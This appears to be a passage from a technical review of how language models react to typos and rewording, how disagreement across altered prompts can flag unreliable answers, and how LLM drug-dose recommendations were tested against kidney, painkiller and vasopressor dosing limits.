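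Suppose the original prompt gives "yes" four times and the changed prompt gives "no" four times. There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two groups of four, and only two of them separate every "yes" from every "no", so the probability of such a split by chance is 2/70, or about 3%. With three answers to each prompt, it would be 2/20, or 10%, so a tester who uses the common 5% threshold could never detect an effect, however large.

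Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a healthcare question by telling models to act in various roles. Medical roles such as doctor or nurse should hardly affect the answer, while roles such as comedian or child might. For GPT-4, no medical role had a significant effect, but comedian and conference reviewer did. For Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, three of the four medical roles had significant effects and none of the other roles did. The researchers made 72 such comparisons, and chance alone would make about four of them significant at the 5% level. They also found that the results depend on which network they used to measure similarity.

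Even a significant result doesn't show which feature of a prompt mattered. If a tester changes a person's gender in a prompt and the answers shift, any other edit might have shifted them just as much. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares changed prompts with ordinary paraphrases as well as with repeats of the original prompt. It found that using repeats alone would substantially overcount real effects. This matters for studies of bias, but less for a sensitivity test, where any reaction to a change that preserves meaning is a warning.

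Running each question more times can't make up for having too few questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of programming tests, could not reliably detect prompt effects smaller than about 5 points with 99 problems. It recommends starting with two or three runs per problem and calculating the uncertainty from the differences between problems, since repeated runs of one problem are not independent evidence.

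### Does the scoring exaggerate the effect?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each. The templates asked the same questions but differed in their instructions and answer format.

A common scoring method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that a model gives to the option letters as the next piece of text. This can misjudge the model's choice when a template asks for an answer such as "I have chosen option B", because the most likely next word is then "I" and the probabilities of the letters don't reliably show which option the model will choose. Other methods search the output for an exact phrase and miss correct answers that are worded differently.

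Hua and colleagues replaced these methods with a language model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one. With the old scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The new scoring reduced the standard deviation to half a point. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The scoring method made little difference on a mathematics benchmark, where the software already recognised equivalent ways of writing an answer.

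This casts doubt on the size of the effects in the FormatSpread study, which mainly used the probabilities of the permitted answers. Sclar and colleagues also tried exact matching, which produced even larger gaps, but that method is rigid too.

However, individual answers can change even when the average stays stable. Hua and colleagues also had three students score the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answer was either right every time or wrong every time. For the other 27%, it switched between right and wrong at least once, and on a very hard science benchmark this happened for 48%. As in the four-question example, the switches mostly cancelled out in the average. Some of them may be repeat variation, since each template ran only once.

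Brittlebench uses software to read the final answer from the model's text instead of using the probability method. Its results for rewording, the closest match to the 12 templates, support Hua and colleagues. Seven of the eight models lost at most 1.2 points, while GPT-5 lost 5.7. GPT-5's result is hard to interpret because it scored lower than the small Qwen3 4B even on unchanged questions. Minimal reasoning or answers the software couldn't read may have lowered its scores.

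Unreadable answers probably explain part of the padding results too. When prompts included worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% without padding and 10.7% with quotation marks as padding. Guessing would score about 20% to 25% on questions with four or five options. A model that only misunderstood the questions should not do much worse than that, so the scoring software probably found no valid answer in many of the outputs. Unreadable answers are still a failure for a company whose software has to read them, but they are easier to detect than wrong answers.

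Romanou and colleagues also analyzed Claude Opus 4.5 separately, excluding every question for which their software could not extract an answer. This gives a rough idea of how much scoring matters for word-level changes. Typos, missing words and extra spaces together lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%, a drop of 2.8 points, compared with an average drop of 5.1 points in the main results. Scoring may not explain the whole difference, because the separate analysis appears to give large benchmarks more weight. Still, accuracy fell even when every answer was readable. The argument in *Flaw or Artifact?* therefore holds up well for rewording but does not explain away the effect of typos, which the paper did not test.

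### Tests of newer models

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, a stronger model than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on four benchmarks with much lighter typos, changing one character in each of 10% of the words. Replacing that character with one from a neighbouring key lowered the model's accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%. Adding fillers such as "um" had little effect on the open models in the same study.

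GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points with extended reasoning and 9.3 without it, starting from almost the same accuracy. Some of that gap could be chance, because the sample was only 100 questions per benchmark. In Brittlebench, step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's drop, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Some of the typos in the newer study may have changed the meaning. Zhu and colleagues found the largest losses in school mathematics, where the failures mostly involved damaged numbers. Romanou and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping typos out of equations and mathematical expressions.

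*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 100 school mathematics problems. Every changed problem had to keep its original numbers. The stronger models coped well with rewording, typos and formatting changes, even at high intensity, but all four failed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. These results seem more encouraging than Brittlebench's, but the two are compatible because Golsefid recorded a collapse only when accuracy fell below 80% of the model's original level. A model that started at 95% could lose 18 points without counting as a collapse.

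*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 620 long scientific problems divided into 3 to 13 steps. Models with higher accuracy on the original problems sometimes lost more accuracy when the researchers changed them. An early change could also have no visible effect for several steps and then cause errors in later ones. These results are only partly comparable with those from tests of typos and rewording, because many of the changes altered the content, for example by adding a false premise.

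### Why wording matters

Typos and rewording seem to affect models in different ways. Language models read text as tokens, which are usually common words or parts of words. A typo such as "porblem" breaks a familiar word into unusual fragments. Zhu and colleagues found that models give these fragments disproportionate weight in attention, the calculation that determines how much each token influences the others. More fragmented prompts were more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one, even after the researchers accounted for length.

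The researchers then tried to repair the damage inside the models. Restoring the original attention pattern while leaving the typos in place made three of four models significantly worse, because attention went to the right positions but the words there were still damaged. Restoring both the attention and the words recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models, but not in the fourth. Simpler remedies, such as running a spell-checker first, did not help consistently.

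Rewording leaves the words intact. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain its effect with a formula similar to the Lipschitz bound. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that a model gives to the right next token for two prompts with the same meaning, and h₀ and h₁ the model's internal values at some layer. Then, approximately,

|log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ slope × |h₁ − h₀|

The slope measures how strongly the output reacts to the internal values at that layer. If the model brought two equivalent prompts close together internally, its outputs would have to be similar. An image classifier brings pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers, but in Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

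A large upper limit allows a large difference but doesn't cause one. Liu and Chu therefore also forced the model's internal values for the two prompts to match at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced the sensitivity. Their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so the explanation may not apply to commercial models.

Training may be part of the reason models are sensitive to wording. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained models on several wordings of each task. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings produced changes in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these changes, which cancelled about a fifth of their size. In fully retrained models, methods that resolved the conflicts nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy.

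### Model size and the choice of wording

Larger models are somewhat less sensitive, but their scores still drop. In Brittlebench, the word-level drop shrank from 9.3 points for Qwen3 4B to 7.5 for the 32B version, and from 9.4 to 7.1 between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. With padding, however, Qwen3 8B lost more than twice as much as the 4B model. Zhu and colleagues also found weaker effects at 70 billion parameters, although swapped letters still lowered school mathematics scores by 13 points. In an older result from Sadrieh's review, however, the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly with size, from 13.3 points for the 7B version of Llama 2's chat model to 15.6 for the 70B version.

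*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models by looking at how combinations of words, such as "green" and "hand" (which together can mean a beginner), contribute to an answer. By this measure, sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when prompts included worked examples. But in the models the paper examined closely, 60% to 80% of the important combinations changed considerably even when a small formatting change left the answer the same. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the calculation behind it was stable.

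Sadrieh found that no template was best for every question, so users can't solve the problem by finding the best wording once and keeping it. On average, 54% of the variability in individual results came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular question. A wording that works well on a benchmark can still fail on a user's own question, so the user has to test the wording on that question.

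## Using small input changes to flag a single unreliable answer

Sensitivity tests on benchmarks show how much typos and rewording lower a language model's average accuracy, but they can also help a user decide whether to trust a single answer. Software asks the model the same question in slightly different ways and warns the user if the answers disagree.

### The check step by step

1. The software sends the user's question to the model and keeps the answer.
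2. It makes k altered copies of the question using meaning-preserving changes, such as a synonym or a different opening phrase, and collects the model's answer to each.
3. It groups the answers that mean the same, such as "1932" and "It opened in 1932". For longer answers, a second, smaller network usually judges whether each of two answers implies the other.
4. It calculates how much the answers disagree.
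5. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, it flags the original answer, and a person or another fallback takes over.

Suppose a model gives ten answers about when a bridge opened: 1932 six times, 1931 three times and 1923 once. The simplest score is the share of answers outside the largest group, which is 0.4. Another is entropy, where p is the share of answers in each group:

H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

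The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. It also depends on how the minority answers divide. If six answers agree, the entropy is 0.67 when the other four all give the same year and 1.23 when they give four different years.

Researchers call this quantity semantic entropy when each group contains answers with the same meaning. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and a 2024 paper in Nature used it to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Their method repeats the unchanged question with sampling switched on. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) explains that this works because answers well supported by the training data tend to cluster, while guesses scatter.

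Repetition tests only one wording, however. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 98% of runs when a user asks "Is the form due on Friday?" and "no" in 98% of runs when the user asks "Is Friday the deadline for the form?" If either question is repeated ten times, there is an 82% chance that all ten answers will match. Asking each question once would reveal the contradiction 96% of the time. Altering the question also works at temperature 0, where repeats are often nearly identical. Even if all the altered versions get the same answer, the next rewording could produce a different one, so agreement is only evidence of stability, not a guarantee like the one from randomized smoothing.

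### Finding ambiguous questions

Sometimes the answers differ because the question has more than one meaning. If a user asks "When did the team win the championship?" without naming the team, a model may pick one without saying so and give a confident answer. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such questions. It collects five answers to the original question and one answer to each altered copy, then scores all of them together. The score is roughly the number of different meanings among the answers, so it is 1 if they all agree and 2 if they form two clearly separate groups.

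The detector edits the input using eleven fixed rules. They replace "largest" with "biggest", expand "Who's" to "Who is", add an opening such as "Hey so", or turn "Who won?" into "Which person won?" The rules don't account for what the sentence means, so some results are clumsy. In one of the paper's examples, "Who won the game?" becomes "Who prevailed the game?"

The researchers accept the clumsy wording because the eleven fixed rules leave the ambiguity intact. A language model has to interpret an ambiguous question before rewording it, and the new version often keeps only that interpretation. In a test on questions about images, using a language model for the rewording lowered the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.64, about the same as for repeating the original question. The AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen ambiguous question a higher score than a randomly chosen clear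 one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Even when a language model only applied the rules, the results were worse than with ordinary software.

The full test used 200 questions from conversations about a text, 500 questions that each came with a Wikipedia passage, and two sets of 720 questions about images. The table shows the average AUROC over the four sets. For the image questions, the researchers replaced Qwen and Llama with models that can process images.

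| Method | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether the question is ambiguous | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, ten repeats | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Best other score, ten repeats | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Small edits by fixed rules | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Small edits to words chosen using the model's internals | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The edits helped with every model, but an AUROC of 0.64 is still low. The results ranged from 0.79 for Gemma on one set of image questions to 0.50 for Llama on the questions with Wikipedia passages. A long passage may lead the model to the same interpretation however the question is worded.

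The detector's larger sample probably doesn't explain all of its gain over the repetition methods, although it can use up to 16 answers per question and they used ten. With Qwen on the Wikipedia questions, the detector scored 0.59 using a single editing rule (six answers), compared with about 0.50 for ten repeats. The score rose to 0.63 with nine rules and didn't improve with two more.

Chen and colleagues also examined the errors on the set where Gemma did best. The detector caught 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Nearly all the questions it missed contained a word such as "this" that could refer to several things in the image. Gemma often interpreted the word the same way after every edit. Almost half of the false alarms were counting questions, where the answers varied because the model had trouble with the image, not the wording.

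A system that detects an ambiguous question can ask the user what they meant. Chen and colleagues tried another approach. They showed Qwen the edited questions that had changed its answers most, along with its answers to them, and asked the original question again. On ambiguous Wikipedia questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 12% to 27%. Showing Qwen extra answers to the original question raised the share to only 21%.

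### Errors that the model repeats

A check based on disagreement fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered "baseball" three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays. Repeated samples come from the same trained network, so taking more of them will not remove an error the network has learned. Rewording the question helps only if the error depends on the wording.

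These errors are common, at least in small models. Darshan and colleagues asked four models factual questions from three collections, three times each, and looked at the questions that a model got wrong every time. They counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three answers agreed. Repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of these cases for Qwen2.5 7B and 62% to 67% for Llama 3.1 8B. For Dream 7B, which generates text by a different method called diffusion, the share was only 16% to 30%.

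Disagreement separated varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but its AUROC for repeated errors was 0.34 to 0.55, no better than guessing. Darshan and colleagues point out that this comparison is partly circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. When they measured differences between the full responses instead, repeated errors were still harder to detect in every test, but by a much smaller margin.

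The good result for varying errors is therefore a misleading guide to overall performance. For Llama on the trivia questions, two thirds of the errors were repeated ones, with an AUROC of 0.55, and the rest had an AUROC of 0.93. The AUROC for all errors together is the average of these two values weighted by their shares, which is only 0.67.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) aims to get more information from input changes by altering the question, removing an influential keyword, and altering the question again. A classifier then uses the resulting changes to predict whether the original answer was correct. The method is most informative when a few parts of the question pull the model towards different answers. This conflict may be absent when the model simply learned a fact wrongly.

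### Looking at gradients instead of answers

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look inside the model for repeated errors. They suggest that a model learns most facts from many different contexts, so its answers have broad support in the network. A memorised error may rest on a few unusual examples and have narrower support. The model can be equally confident in both cases, but a disturbance should reveal the difference in support.

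Their method, Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS), measures the disturbance with gradients. Developers use gradients in training to work out how to adjust a network. A gradient lists, for each adjustable number, how strongly and in which direction a small change would affect the probability of a given answer. EPGS calculates gradients for the last block of layers without changing the network:

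1. The model answers the question. Software finds the key name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan", and ignores the words around it.
2. EPGS treats this name as if it were correct and calculates the gradient g.
3. It adds random noise to the question's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside the model.
4. It calculates the gradient again for the same name, giving g′, and combines the two:

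score = |g| × (1 − cos(g, g′))

Here |g| is the length of the first gradient, and the cosine is 1 if both gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If |g| is 10, a cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 1, and a cosine of 0.2 gives a score of 8. A high score suggests an error. The score was 20 when Llama 3 8B correctly named the troposphere as the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and 87 when it wrongly named Oracle, rather than Ceefax, as the world's first teletext service.

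To test EPGS on repeated errors, Liew and colleagues had the model answer each question five times and kept only the questions it answered consistently. The table shows each method's AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones.

| Model | Question set | Semantic entropy | Best of six existing methods | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B | SQuAD | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
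| Llama 2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

EPGS came first every time, but it was far ahead only on SQuAD. Semantic entropy should be useless if the answers are all the same, so its score of 0.71 in one row suggests that the filter let some varying answers through. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is a clearer case, with semantic entropy scoring between 0.42 and 0.55 on three models and EPGS between 0.66 and 0.70.

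The results also depend on how the researchers decided which answers were wrong. In a broader test without the consistency filter, EPGS beat all six methods in all 12 combinations of model and question set when a neural network judged how similar each answer was in meaning to the reference answer. When the researchers counted shared words instead, EPGS came first in only six combinations. Some of the reference answers are doubtful. In one example, the model answered "GED" when asked which certificate people often earn after high school, and the researchers counted this as an error because the reference answer was "elementary school education certificate".

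It is also unclear how much the noise contributes. The theory behind EPGS assumes a small disturbance, but by default the total noise was 14 times as large as the embeddings for Llama 3 8B and 47 times as large for Mistral 7B, which leaves little of the question intact. With a hundredth of the noise, the AUROC for Llama 3 on TriviaQA was still 0.81. Much of the method's performance may therefore come from the length of the original gradient.

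Customers of a closed model can't use EPGS, because calculating a gradient requires the model's internal numbers. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that EPGS may flag rare facts, which a model can also learn from only a few examples. They also acknowledge that it relies on a key name in the answer, so it doesn't suit computer code or abstract arguments.

### Finding the uncertain step

In a long chain of reasoning, a flag on the whole answer doesn't show which part is unreliable. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add noise to the embeddings of both the question and the finished answer, then measure how much the probability of each piece of text in the answer changes. They score each sentence by its most sensitive piece.

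In one puzzle, football players swap positions. The model writes that Alice is playing right midfielder and swaps with Claire, but then wrongly gives Claire's new position as "left midfielder". Adding noise lowered the probability of "left" from 77% to 70% and raised that of the correct word, "right", from 22% to 30%. A later sentence began with "At", which had a probability of only 25%, but noise barely changed that probability. The alternatives, "After" and "Now", would have led to the same conclusion. A detector that looked only for improbable words would have flagged "At" instead of "left".

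Wen and colleagues tested random noise, repeated 20 times, and a single change in the direction that most reduces the probability of the whole answer. They tried both on 300 mathematics answers and 300 logic answers from each of three small models. Every answer contained a wrong step. The directed change ranked the first wrong step in the top 10% of sentences in 34% to 45% of cases, compared with 15% to 27% for a method that looks for the least probable word. On harder science questions with two stronger open models, it did so in 32% and 36% of cases.

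That is good enough to guide a reviewer but not to replace one. In another test, the researchers had GPT-5.6 inspect the top 10% of sentences in doubtful answers to precalculus questions and suggest corrections. Llama's accuracy was 43% with a majority vote over several answers and 51% with GPT-5.6's suggestions. It stayed at 43% when GPT-5.6 inspected sentences chosen by their least probable words.

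The noise worked less well for detecting false claims. In biographies of celebrities, it separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68, while comparing several biographies of the same person reached 0.78 to 0.89. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts and faulty reasoning arise in different ways. Their method also requires access to the model's internals.

### How many flags are right

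A detector's usefulness depends on how common errors are. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a detector flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 35 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, so only 35 of its 130 flags (27%) are right. Among the 870 answers it doesn't flag, 15 are wrong.

The detector can still be worth using. If a person needs five minutes to check an answer, checking the 130 flagged ones takes 11 hours and finds 35 errors, while checking all 1,000 takes 83 hours. The unflagged answers have an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 5% for the full set.

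The next table varies the example. The last row shows a weaker detector with an AUROC of 0.70, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Case | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| Higher threshold | 50 | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| Less accurate model | 300 | 210 | 70 | 75% |
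| More accurate model | 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% |
| Weaker detector | 50 | 15 | 95 | 14% |

As models become more accurate, a larger share of flags will be false alarms, even if the detector is just as good. Users may then start to ignore the flags. This problem is often hard to see in published tests because so many of their cases should be flagged. In the test of the ambiguity detector on Gemma, 89% of the flags were right, but three quarters of the questions were ambiguous. If only 5% had been ambiguous, about one flag in eight would have been right at the same detection and false alarm rates.

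The original example is also optimistic, because with the same bell curves, catching 70% of errors at a 10% false alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.90, which few of the detectors described above reached. Repeated errors make it harder still. Suppose 35 of the 50 errors are repeated and the check flags them no more often than correct answers. It would then catch three or four of those 35, and at most 18 or 19 of the 50 even if it caught all 15 others.

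Users have to choose the threshold by testing the detector on answers they have already checked, preferably ones from their own work. They should then measure the detector's performance on other answers, since a threshold usually looks best on the data used to choose it. A hospital might accept many false alarms to catch one more error, while a shop running a chatbot probably would not.

### The cost of extra answers

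With k altered copies, each question takes k + 1 calls to the model. For k = 10 and 1,000 questions, that is 10,000 extra calls. Software can send the copies at the same time, so the user may not wait much longer, but the owner pays for about eleven times as much computing. Grouping the answers adds a smaller amount of computing. Eleven answers form 55 pairs, and the second network has to compare each pair in both directions.

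Testing fewer altered copies of an input saves money but misses more unreliable answers. If a model changes its answer on one in five altered copies, three copies will all agree with the original answer 51% of the time, and ten copies will all agree 11% of the time. A system can also save money by checking only answers that matter, such as those that trigger an action.

Methods that reuse the original answer take less computing time. On one graphics processor, Wen and colleagues' directed noise added 0.28 seconds to an answer that took 12.8 seconds to generate. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no extra runs. It detects sudden shifts in the probabilities of the next piece of text while the model writes one answer, which is possible on closed models whose owners provide those probabilities. On school mathematics problems,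 the size of the largest shift predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74. Models often recovered from early shifts, but late shifts more often ended in a wrong answer. This method doesn't alter the input, so it could serve as a first filter for choosing which questions get the full check.

### Long answers and agents

Short answers are easy to group, but two long reports will almost never agree on everything. Software can split a report into separate claims and check whether each appears in the other reports. Checking a report with 40 claims against the reports from ten altered copies of the input takes 400 comparisons. A claim may also be missing from another report only because that report covers something else. In reasoning tasks, claims depend on one another, and Wen and colleagues found that checking whether each sentence recurs in other answers also flags the sentences after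 the first mistake.

Agents' actions are harder to compare because two agents can read the same files in a different order and reach the same result, while two other series of actions can differ only in the name of the folder they delete. If a task takes 20 steps and the agent's action on an altered copy of the input matches the original action 95% of the time at each step, the whole series will match only about 36% of the time, even if every difference is harmless.

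Comparing final results avoids this problem, but every altered copy then has to carry out the task, which could repeat actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Developers can run the copies in an isolated test system. They can also pause the agent before a risky action, ask each copy what it would do next, and compare only those proposals.

### What guardrail packages offer

Developers might look for such a check in an existing guardrail package. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) compared six: Llama Guard, NVIDIA NeMo, Guardrails AI, TruLens, Guidance AI and LMQL. All six had some protection against hallucinations and toxic language, and three could assess uncertainty. None had any support for robustness, which the survey uses to mean that a model keeps performing well when someone alters its input, including with typos.

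The finding still appears to hold for NeMo. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, NeMo's hallucination check generates two extra responses by default and prompts the language model to judge whether they are consistent with the original. This is a repetition check with k = 2, and the page describes no change to the user's question. Guardrails AI is harder to judge from a table published in 2025 because its online catalogue, *The Guardrails Hub*, offers 65 checks, including ones for banned words, toxic language and mentions of competitors. Outside the six, the open package *UQLM* (2025) gives each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1. Its checks for closed models also compare several responses to the same prompt.

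A developer could turn any of these repetition checks into a sensitivity test by editing the question before each repeat. Chen and colleagues' fixed rules for these edits need only a dictionary of synonyms and some templates. Such a check is meant to catch accidental errors, since people who know how a detector works can craft inputs that defeat it.

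## Drug doses recommended by language models

A drug dose is a number, so software can compare it with a permitted range and measure how much it changes when a user repeats the question. This makes dosing one of the easier medical uses of language models to check from outside the model. But the right range depends on the patient, and a lot of medical advice contains no number.

### Three kidney patients and six systems

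Antibiotic doses are hard to set for people with failing kidneys. Healthy kidneys remove many drugs from the blood, and a dialysis machine removes them at a different rate. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, tested whether free AI systems could set such doses. Between July and September 2025, six investigators entered the same three invented cases into six systems:

- a 25-year-old woman of 60 kg who had stopped producing urine and needed the antibiotic cefepime
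- an 11-year-old boy of 35 kg on continuous dialysis who also needed cefepime
- a 2-year-old girl of 10 kg on unusually intensive continuous dialysis who needed another antibiotic, meropenem

The investigators, who included kidney specialists, pharmacologists and pharmacists, had reviewed the literature and agreed on suitable doses beforehand. An answer was a full match if it gave the same dose, interval and infusion time, and a partial match if it gave only the same total daily dose. They also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. To measure how much the answers varied when a case was repeated, each investigator gave one system every case three times, in a new browser session each time.

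| System | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Identical pairs among three repeats | Mean variation in daily dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 2.25 of 3 | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69% | 69% | 1.5 of 3 | 126% |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 0.25 of 3 | 108% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 1.5 of 3 | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% | 0.5 of 3 | 469% |
| Google Gemini | 28% | 6% | 0.75 of 3 | 248% |

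The last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest dose as a percentage of the lowest. For example, doses of 200 and 2,000 mg would differ by 900%. ChatGPT's average of 469% means its highest dose was, on average, more than five times its lowest for the same patient and the same question. OpenEvidence, which its makers trained on medical literature, was both the most accurate and the most consistent.

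The models rank differently depending on whether one counts changed answers or measures how much the answers changed. Claude almost never recommended the same treatment twice, but its doses varied less than those of Perplexity, which repeated its recommendations more often. Claude's figure excludes the times it declined to recommend a dose.

The sample is very small. There were only three cases, and a single investigator produced all the repeats for each system, so one extreme answer can dominate an average. The systems are also old by now, with ChatGPT running on GPT-5 and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's agreement depends on the reference, falling from 69% to 28% when Lexicomp replaces the investigators' own review. But disagreement between references can't explain why one system gives the same patient very different doses on different runs. Variation this large between repeats would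 also hide most effects of rewording the question.

### A dose that was too low

One of Claude's answers for the 2-year-old girl shows how an output limit can fail. Claude correctly converted the dialysis flow to her body size and used a published model to estimate how fast her body would clear the drug. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day without explaining how it calculated the dose. The literature supports 80 to 120 mg per kilogram a day, which is 800 to 1,200 mg for a 10 kg child. She would have received at most half the lowest suitable dose, which could leave the infection untreated.

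The next table applies four possible output limits to this answer. The figures in the first and third rows are invented.

| Output limit | Daily dose permitted for this child | Result for 320–400 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for any patient | up to 6,000 mg | accepts |
| Maximum for her weight | up to 1,200 mg | accepts |
| Minimum for her weight, low enough for children with failed kidneys and no dialysis | at least 100 mg | accepts |
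| Range for her weight and her treatment | 800–1,200 mg | rejects |

A maximum dose limit can't catch an underdose. A minimum based on weight alone doesn't help much either, because it has to be low enough for children whose bodies remove the drug slowly. This child's dialysis removed it quickly, and she was still producing urine. The investigators also asked each system what to do if she stopped producing urine, and a good limit would have to change then too.

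The same answer contained a second error that is much easier to catch. Claude stated that its daily dose was equivalent to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram an hour, when the correct figure is 1.3 to 1.7. A nurse who set the pump by the hourly figure would have given the child 3,120 to 4,080 mg a day, ten times the dose Claude had recommended and about three times the suitable one. A maximum dose for her weight would have prevented this, and so would a check that the two figures agree, which needs no medical knowledge.

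The University of York's white paper on guardrails makes the general point that a rule can easily catch an absurd dose but not a plausible wrong one. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who produced no urine, in whom the drug could build up and harm the nervous system. A rule based on the ordinary adult maximum would not catch this overdose, because adults with healthy kidneys can receive up to 6,000 mg a day.

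To catch such errors, an output limit needs the patient's weight, kidney function and dialysis settings, plus a source that gives the dose range for those values. Software with all of this can nearly calculate the dose without the language model, so the model adds less to the choice of dose as the limit improves.

### Painkiller questions from the public

A newer test covers simpler drugs and more recent models. For *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) and ibuprofen, mostly from Reddit. Two annotators used the official product labels to mark 74 of the proposed doses as permitted, 114 as prohibited and 42 as impossible to judge without more information. Eight models answered each question five times, and each model's most common answer counted as its result.

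The models' accuracy ranged from 45% to 62%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 50%. The models approved between 14% and 61% of the prohibited doses.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent model. On average, 93.6% of its answers to a question matched its most common answer, but only 54.8% of its final answers were right. It answered 230 questions five times each, and about 74 of the 1,150 answers differed from the usual one, so at least 156 questions received five identical answers. Only 126 final answers were right, so at least 30 questions received the same wrong answer all five times, and a check based on repetition would miss those errors. Many of the model's errors were cautious, though. It approved 15% of the prohibited doses and correctly rejected 48%, and for most of the others it replied that it needed more information.

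The questions also show that one limit per drug is not enough. A Reddit user asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, approved this because it checked only the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg. Each dose was twice the benchmark's single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. Software that checked only the daily total would make the same mistake. An adequate output limit has to cover the single dose, the time between doses and the total over any 24 hours. These limits differ between products with the same active ingredient.

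Kousar and colleagues wrote a simple program to apply such rules. It searched each question for the drug, the dose and the times, then compared them with the label. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. The label's limits are clear, but people describe what they have taken in too many ways for a simple text search to recognize.

Instructions to be careful did not solve the problem either. When the researchers added a reminder to check the strength, timing, earlier doses and missing information, GPT-5.4-mini no longer approved any prohibited doses. But it then correctly answered only 31 of the 188 questions that had a clear answer, much as an output limit with too narrow a range would reject many safe doses. Supplying the facts from the labels made all eight models more accurate, with GPT-5.6-terra reaching 67%, but made six of them worse at detecting missing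 information.

### When the change in dose is the danger

Some doses are dangerous only because they differ too much from the previous dose. Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The concentration of one common vasopressor falls by half within seconds or minutes. A sudden large increase in dose can cause very high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sudden decrease can make blood pressure collapse, so clinicians usually change the dose gradually.

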